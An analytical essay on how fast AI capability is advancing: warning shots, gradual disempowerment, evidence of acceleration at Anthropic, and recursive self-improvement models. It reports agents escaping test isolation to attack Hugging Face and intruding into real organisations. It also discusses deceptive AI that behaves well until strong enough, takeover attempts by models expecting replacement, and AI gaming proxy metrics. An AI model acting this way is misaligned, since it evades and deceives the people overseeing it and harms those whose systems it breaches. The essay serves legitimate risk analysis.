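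An invented example shows how speed matters. Suppose people get used to any level of AI within six months, and become alarmed only if AI gains 10 index points in that time. AI stands still for a while and then starts to improve. At 15 points a year it never gains more than 7.5 points in six months, so nobody is alarmed, even if it eventually gains 100. At 30 points a year, people are alarmed after four months. The alarm requires

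speed > (change that alarms people) / (time they take to get used to it)

which in this case is 20 points a year. Faster progress makes the danger more visible, but it also leaves less time to respond. With the eight-month response lag used earlier, AI has gained 10 + ⅔ × speed points by the time safeguards arrive. If AI becomes dangerous after a gain of 30 points, people respond in time only if the speed is between 20 and 30 points a year. Below that range they never notice, and above it they notice too late.

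A sudden jump can give a better warning than gradual progress. If AI gains 15 points overnight and then improves slowly, everyone notices while the danger is still some way off. But after a 40-point jump, AI would already be dangerous on the day people noticed.

### What makes an alarm work

People react to events more than to index scores. In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an event, usually a harmful one, that persuades people to prevent something much worse. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions for one to work. The event has to happen early enough, make a strong impression, and be sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody needs to have a policy ready.

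A jump in capability would add suddenness and surprise, but it wouldn't make people blame AI or draw the right conclusion. COVID-19 was sudden and caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. If AI helped somebody create the next one, investigators might never find out. Even if they did, many people would want more AI to help develop treatments. After hackers used its Claude model in a 2025 campaign, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence.

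Past disasters have a mixed record of changing policy. AI Impacts gives the example of the oil spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, after which the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers. The evidence on extreme weather is weaker. Only some studies find that people worry more about climate change after such an event, and the effect on policy is even less clear. The oil spill had an obvious cause and an engineering remedy, while climate change only makes a given storm more likely. An AI agent breaking into a company's computers is more like the oil spill, but harm from slow changes, such as AI's growing influence on what people believe, is harder to trace to a cause, as with extreme weather.

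Small accidents can also reassure people. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes this pattern in industry, where it is called the normalisation of deviance. When something goes wrong without serious consequences, people who would rather not stop work conclude that the work is safe after all. After a major accident, investigators usually find many earlier incidents of this kind.

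Fixing small failures promptly might make larger ones harder to foresee. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) suggests that people may not agree on an expensive response until they get a clear warning, and that if they deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. This is a problem for most safety work, which relies on repeated testing and repair. Small failures are still worth fixing, but developers could at least publish the ones they fix so that outsiders learn from them too.

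There are also reasons to expect useful warnings. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers frequently retrain and replace their models. A model that expects to be replaced before it is strong enough to take over might make a clumsy attempt early. Yudkowsky's deceptive AI behaves well for a year while it grows stronger, but to wait that long, it needs to know that its goals will survive.

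### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

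*What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives summoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing. On the same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and by mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the industry to pace itself.

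Judged by the list above, the Hugging Face attack was a good warning in several ways. It took only a few days, it surprised people, and AI was clearly responsible, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its agents. But it did little harm that ordinary people could feel. In the same month, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, which affects daily life much more directly, but investigators hadn't confirmed whether AI played any part.

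The attention a cyberattack gets seems to depend heavily on how visible its harm is. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two earlier attacks, neither of which involved AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's control systems, yet it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, and the White House got involved.

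The letters to OpenAI show that an AI incident can get the attention of officials from both levels of American government without killing anyone, but not that it can change the law. A briefing and a demand to keep records start an inquiry but don't limit what a company may test. The pause in training was OpenAI's own decision.

*Warning shots*, an essay by someone who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, is fairly hopeful, arguing that most people would care about the dangers of AI if they paid attention and understood them, so even a fairly harmless event like the Hugging Face attack can help. It also observes that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Because concern was already rising before the intrusions, their effect is hard to measure. The main essay in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people recognise a warning only if they already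 have some idea of what it warns of. If so, the public debate in the months before July may have mattered as much as the attack.

### Handing over decisions

*What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe that could happen without sudden AI progress. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A developer can train an AI to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work. It is much harder to train an AI to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly check whether he chose well.

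People will therefore give AI measurable substitutes for what they want. They might ask it to reduce complaints about the police, for example, when what they want is safety. At first this works. But as AI gets better at reaching the target, it finds ways to reduce complaints without making anyone safer, such as hiding the police's failures or discouraging people from complaining. People notice some of these problems and add new rules. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they hand that job to AI as well, with another measurable target.

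Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People will really be getting richer for a while, and experts will disagree about whether the changes are good. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he compares the later stages to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. By then, people will have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop anyone who tries to reverse the change.

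The second half of his account ends more violently, in a sudden catastrophe, even though AI capability rises smoothly throughout. Some AI systems may seek influence for its own sake, and while they are weak, the best way to get it is to be useful and look harmless. As people automate more of the economy, they reach a point where they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to cooperate.

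Christiano says that fast progress makes all this worse, though he would be worried even if it took several years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every three months AI takes over 5% of the decisions that people still make. People's share falls to half its original level after about three and a half years, and to 13% after ten. At 10% every three months, it falls to half in about 20 months. Each step is small in either case, but if people can only reverse course while they still make most of the decisions, they have about half as long to do so at the faster rate. If progress is very fast, AI might become dangerous before it spreads through the economy. Christiano expects much the same problems in that case, but inside one AI laboratory.

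Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that the whole handover of control to AI could take only a few years, like a "slow" takeoff.

Part of the handover can happen without any progress in AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. It gains power over its users as they stop questioning its answers. Suppose a user checks nine answers out of ten at first, and one in ten a year later. The share of advice that the user follows or repeats without checking has risen from 10% to 90%, although the model hasn't changed. Testers might correctly find before release that no single answer could do much harm, and still miss the danger from this growing reliance. The danger is a state hazard in the earlier sense, since it grows with time, and a pause in AI development wouldn't stop it.

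### Losing control of AI that does as it is told

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues gave the broader problem its usual name, "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI becomes better than human experts in each. In this scenario, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions, and it produces more and more of what people read and watch. Governments also come to rely on AI, and may run efficiently without much need for voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the argument in detail.

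Even if no AI seeks power, people can gradually lose influence, and losing it in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Workers who can strike have some power over their government, and a government that needs their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, workers have less power and the government has less reason to look after them.

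In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees with part of this. Cultures have always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and he thinks culture becomes more frightening once that is no longer necessary. But he finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when the AI is misaligned or a few people end up with power over everyone else. The other versions worry him much less than AI that actively seeks power, because if an AI faithfully serves its owner, the owner can tell it to stop.

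One possible answer is that AI may be loyal to an institution rather than to the person who formally runs it. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what happens to the money. Future ministers or shareholders could likewise keep their titles while AI systems carry on the work in their name. But the example supports this argument less well than it seems to, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and helped to overthrow another, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

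Competition better explains why owners might not step in. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such a team works faster, customers may choose it even when its results reflect the AI's habits more than its human members' values. Other workers would then have to adopt the same methods. Each of them could stop using AI at any time, but would lose business. Faster progress would increase this pressure, because a worker or company that waited six months would fall further behind.

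Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out the ways people resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules protecting them from AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers are often better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals.

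This is a good reason to doubt that people will gradually lose power without resisting, but they might not win. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to contain a revolution. People would therefore do better to resist early, before the police and army depend on AI.

He also argues that political change can be sudden even when AI progress is steady, because ideas spread much faster than the grievances behind them. He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", an abrupt break in society caused by people *expecting* very advanced AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. This makes it less safe to assume that people will get used to each new model. Years of apparent indifference could end in a few months of strikes and new laws, or in violence.

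### Nobody in particular to stop

When progress is gradual, several developers may have a dangerous capability by the time a government has decided what to do about the first, whereas after a jump only one has it and a government that finds out knows whom to stop. Stopping only the first of several developers achieves little, as its managers can point out, and any agreement has to include even the least careful one. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, a slow takeoff would therefore offer many opportunities to influence events but "no real locus of control".

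Faster progress may or may not increase the number of developers who reach a dangerous level before a government acts. Suppose the government takes a year to act after the first developer reaches that level. If developers reach it three months apart whatever the speed, four more will have reached it by then. But if each is 5 index points behind the one before, as can happen when they all benefit from the same published ideas, three more will reach it within the year if progress is 15 points a year, and six more if it is 30.

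If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2% with one developer, about 8% with four and 13% with seven. By this measure, a jump that leaves only one developer is safer, provided that developer is as careful and well prepared as the others would have been. A developer whose safety methods had just stopped working could easily face a risk above 8%. The developers' risks may also not be independent, since they often use similar methods and could all overlook the same fault.

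Gradual progress at least leaves governments and courts working as these developers arrive. They can make rules for all of them and improve the rules as they learn, but the rules will differ between countries. Jedlička notes that the European Union has comparatively strict AI laws and China has binding rules of its own, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. These differences could be useful in dealing with job losses or growing dependence on AI advice, because countries that move slowly can see what happens to the others while they can still turn back. But a new pathogen or an AI that copies itself across borders wouldn't stay in the country that allowed it, so weak laws there would also endanger people in countries with strict ones.

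## Has AI progress already changed speed, and could it jump?

AI Impacts counted how often other technologies have jumped, which is one way to judge how likely AI is to jump. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

### Jumps in the history of technology

By 2020, AI Impacts had extended its search for sudden jumps to nearly forty technological trends. It had found ten events that each clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much warmer temperatures than earlier ones.

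Whether a technology shows a jump depends heavily on the measure. In energy released per kilogram, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts also often studied a technology because somebody had suggested that it contained a jump, so a random set of technologies would presumably contain fewer. Old records are sparse, so a trend may rest on a handful of data points. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in AI Impacts' data, but that trend covered only two years of competition results.

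The rarity of such jumps is also less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because AI Impacts counts only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. When AI gains 15 index points a year, a ten-year jump is 150 points, more than seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A one-year jump would not make the list, but at 15 points it is larger than the 10-point jump that left defenders exposed for eight months in the response-lag model. The faster a technology is already moving, the more damage a jump of only a year or so can do, and there is little historical evidence of how common such small jumps are.

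### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better than a simple one, so a good fit to the past is poor evidence that progress has accelerated. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models in the record, measured how badly the curve predicted later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

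Epoch AI ran this test on four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several sets of mathematics problems. On these three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. So Epoch AI found a jump and a change of speed that happened at the same time and may have had the same cause.

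The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it jumped. On any single measure, several smooth, upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. All of these fits show progress getting faster, but the smooth curves have no jump. Developers also made several changes in the same few months. They began to let models use more computation on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and taught models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI can't tell which of these changes mattered most.

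Companies may simply have released models more often, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of them designed to remove this effect, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

The fourth measure, which Epoch AI derived from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. That might explain the result, but so might a lack of data, since the record covers only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training by reward works well. Nobody has shown that AI's progress in judging, say, a legal strategy or a research plan sped up by the same amount.

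An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, put the break in April 2024. After that, the best index score rose about 90% faster, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update of that measure, gives the old estimate as 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months, and the newer trend as about tenfold growth a year. By the rough rule of 5 index points per doubling, those rates equal about 9 and 17 points a year. The two measures agree well, but they score many of the same models, so they aren't independent evidence.

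Recent time horizons are hard to interpret. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. It was clearly better than earlier models, but no one could tell by how much, and the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. The best evidence for the period since then comes from inside a company.

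### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

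News reports give several different ranges for the result, because METR gave several, and they answer different questions.

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for the growth of AECI scores, if METR's method of analysis is right |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates METR got when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not surprise METR, given everything it saw |

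If the old pace was 15 points a year, the lowest of these figures would mean 16.5 points a year and the highest 45. The low end would be a small increase, but METR's central view is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks roughly equals that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

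Anthropic's estimates rose as newer models came into the data. In September it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes, and at 1.7 in the corresponding document for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. A trend that depends on its last few points deserves some suspicion, but a real change of speed would look the same, with each new model a little further above the old line.

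METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with research, but calls that figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times the old one, that estimate means AI's help accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, a difference few outsiders would notice.

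Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version understated the acceleration overall. The trivial numerical difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated at a factor of 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated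 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also finds it plausible that models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it said these details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Even readers who saw all the evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion.

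METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a view on it. Bot Mutiny reports all of this from METR's own disclosures. None of it suggests that the 1.9 figure is wrong, but the missing check leaves a gap, because the division of computing power would have helped to show whether safety work was speeding up too.

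Anthropic's benchmarks are an imperfect measure of progress. Models now get nearly everything right on many of them, and the tasks have answers that are easy to verify, like those on which Epoch AI found acceleration in 2024. METR warns that the focus on verifiable tasks may exaggerate progress, but it has also seen signs that the AECI sometimes understates growth in models' real-world abilities.

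If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to normal would also look like acceleration. Suppose they had been gaining 10 points a year while the best models from any company gained 14. A 1.9-fold speedup would bring them to 19 points a year, only about 1.4 times the industry's old pace. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

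Scores from public models are evidence against a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show the best public score rising by about 14 points a year over two years. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 in October 2025, the average over those two years would have been around 20. If it had risen by a factor of 1.4, the average would have been between 16 and 17, which is much harder to tell from 14 with so few models. The data are therefore compatible with a modest speedup, and they don't rule out a doubling among unreleased models.

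Given these doubts, the claim that Anthropic has sped up is much easier to defend than the claim that AI has doubled the company's speed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to determine by how much. With Anthropic's shares about to go on sale, he has a commercial interest in the company looking productive, but he also has an interest in it looking safe, and the finding doesn't help with that.

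### One large step or a steeper line?

A jump and a change of speed can look identical for months. Suppose AI has been gaining 15 points a year. It could jump 7.5 points in January and then continue at 15 a year, or it could speed up to 30 a year in January without a jump. Either way, it would be 7.5 points above the old trend at the end of June, and only later results could show which had happened. By the end of December, it would still be 7.5 points above the old trend after a jump, but 15 points above it after a change of speed.

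Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, faced this problem in early 2026, around the arrival of Claude Mythos. One of his explanations was that Mythos was a much bigger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Training a larger model ahead of the usual schedule brings future progress forward, and the company can't keep doing that at the same rate. Such a gain would be a jump, but progress would then slow until the schedule caught up.

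Todd also considered two explanations under which the faster progress would last. Models might be acquiring general skills for working on their own, so that scores on long tasks rise faster and faster. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. He thought the second unlikely, and leaned towards the larger model or another cause that wouldn't imply any feedback.

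He may well have been right at the time, since METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part early on. But the scores of unreleased models later ruled out a single step at Mythos, so Anthropic's record since October 2025 fits a change of speed better than a jump. The clearest candidate for a jump is still the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though a smooth curve fits that period almost as well.

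### How research could speed itself up

If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, the next question is whether the process feeds on itself. A simple model shows what that depends on. Call the efficiency of AI software A, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. Let R be all the research that people and AI have ever put into improving the software. Later improvements are usually harder to find than earlier ones, and the model expresses this with a single number, r, the number of times A doubles when R doubles once:

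A ∝ R^r

To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). If r is 1, total research has to double. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple, and if r is 2, an increase of about 41% is enough.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Whenever A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research gets done twice as fast. The next doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and it proceeds at twice the rate. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is therefore

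2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the work and keeps improving. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
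|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 6,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

If r stayed at 1.5, any number of doublings would fit into about nineteen and a half months. In reality the software would reach some limit first, and r would probably fall as the easier improvements ran out.

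### What is r?

Researchers' views range from the top row of the table to the bottom row. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at about 1.2 when AI first automates research, but allowed for values from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Researchers at Epoch AI found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose history is unusually well documented. That value would mean that progress slows down. But nobody knows whether chess programs are a good guide to language models, and researchers can't test r by rerunning the history of AI with twice the research effort.

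Ramez Naam argued for a low r in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014), long before there was any data on language models. He argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the work needed grows with the square of the intelligence, r is 0.5 and each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the last.

Naam's argument is a useful correction to the idea that self-improvement must explode, but it doesn't settle much. Its conclusion depends on the exponent, which he reasoned about from other difficult computing problems. It also depends on how improvement is measured. Unlike "twice as efficient", "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, and a doubling of efficiency might be a small, fairly easy gain in intelligence.

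A shortage of chips could also stop the process, even when r is above 1. The formula counts only thinking as research, but researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers then produces only about 1.41 times as much research. The ratio becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), so r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last, compared with 21% less time under the original formula. This is pessimistic in one respect, because more efficient software may also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

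In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Labour replaces computing power easily in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that second version, the supply of chips would limit progress even with an unlimited number of AI researchers.

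METR began its study at Anthropic with a similar expectation. Diminishing returns and the reliance on more computation made a clear acceleration seem unlikely unless some other input grew a great deal. By the end, METR had seen no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the final one. Anthropic also redacted the details that outsiders would need to choose between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model.

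### How much help would it take to double the pace?

People at Anthropic still mostly use AI to assist with research, and staff told METR that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help it would take to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

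Cotra notes that models improve through better software and more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup must come from software. If each contributed half of the old pace, software progress must triple to double the overall pace, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If software contributed two thirds, it must go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is between 2.5 and 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

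Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. Her model, like the square-root model above, gives them equal weight, so tripling software progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. This makes her range 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times.

That last step is larger than it may look, because AI has to help more and more to sustain a faster pace. Suppose that the total amount of research ever done normally doubles every year, and that AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten and the multiplier then stays at ten. Ignoring experiments, the total grows ten times as fast on the first day, but it soon becomes large compared with what the researchers add to it. After a year its percentage growth rate is only 1.8 times what it would have been, and after two years 1.3 times.

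A tenfold "uplift" in Cotra's sense means that each researcher thinks, reads, writes and does everything else ten times as fast. This differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but Infobae reports that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

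A different calculation gives a lower figure. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and finds that every standard economic model he tries implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. AI-written code may well be longer than human code for the same job, which would make the true uplift smaller.

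The range of METR's estimate matters a great deal because the labour required rises much faster than the speedup. If software and computation contribute equally, and ignoring diminishing returns, an overall speedup of 1.3 times requires about 2.6 times as much labour, a speedup of 1.9 requires about 8 times as much, and a speedup of 3 requires 25 times as much. "About twice as fast" could therefore describe a company with very good coding tools or one whose researchers have become far more productive, and the public evidence fits either.

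Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, as better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. An extrapolation she calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. It might fail because, under the formula, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. The two cases differ only once there is little left to automate, when progress fades at 0.7 and keeps accelerating at 1.5. METR's finding that AI has sped up AI research is therefore good evidence that the loop exists, but very little evidence about whether it can sustain itself.

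### Could feedback produce a jump?

Even the explosive cases in the table are continuous. AI passes through every level of efficiency, and at r = 1.5 the tenth doubling still takes about two weeks. But feedback can change the speed of progress very abruptly, because the last tasks left to people have an outsized effect on the pace.

Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly, so that only the human share takes any time. If people still do 8% of the original work, the labour speedup is 12.5 times. If they do 4%, it is 25 times, and if they do 1%, it is 100 times. With Cotra's equal weights, and again before diminishing returns, the overall pace is

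0.5 + 0.5 × √(labour speedup)

compared with the old one. That gives about 2.3 times at 8%, 3 times at 4% and 5.5 times at 1%. Going from no automation to 92% raises the pace by 1.3 times its old value, and automating seven of the last eight percentage points adds another 3.2. On a scale where the old pace was 15 points a year, the last change would take it from 34 points a year to 82.

How abrupt this would be depends on the tasks. If some are much harder to automate than others, people will keep doing them for years and the pace will rise in small stages. But if most of the remaining human work requires the same new ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running, one model with that ability could take over nearly all of it. METR's interviews contain some evidence for each outcome. The most important parts of training still depend on people, but researchers also reported "signs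 of life" from AI doing those parts on its own.

At 82 points a year, models released three months apart would differ by about 20 points. That is more than a year of progress at the old pace, so each release would look like a jump to people outside the company.

A real break in capability would more likely come from a new method than from feedback alone. Reasoning models are a precedent, since on Epoch AI's best-fitting lines they brought both a higher starting point and a steeper slope. Byrnes expects a new kind of learning, in which AI builds up and corrects its own knowledge as people do, and that could be another such method. AIs doing research might find it sooner than human researchers would. If they did, progress would already be faster when the jump came, so a jump of the same number of index points would equal fewer years of progress at that pace.

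## How do developers' safety policies respond to acceleration?

Several leading AI companies have published policies that tie safeguards to *capability thresholds*. Each threshold combines a level of ability, a way to tell whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards required once it has. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when AI can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards at that level include programs that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections.

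Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is. The critic thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake.

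Most thresholds in developers' safety policies don't depend on how quickly a capability develops. A model that can help build a bioweapon is dangerous whether that ability took ten years to develop or appeared overnight. For AI research, however, Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress, because faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy arrive very quickly.

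### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration.

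In Anthropic's example, training computation triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computation still only triples that year, methods have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra's calculation has the same threefold speedup.

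In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified the wording in April. It said the change didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, but the two readings differ substantially. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

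A fixed baseline from before AI helped much keeps people from getting used to each new pace. If Anthropic compared each year only with the previous one, its pace could rise by 50% a year and be five times as fast after four years without ever doubling in a single year.

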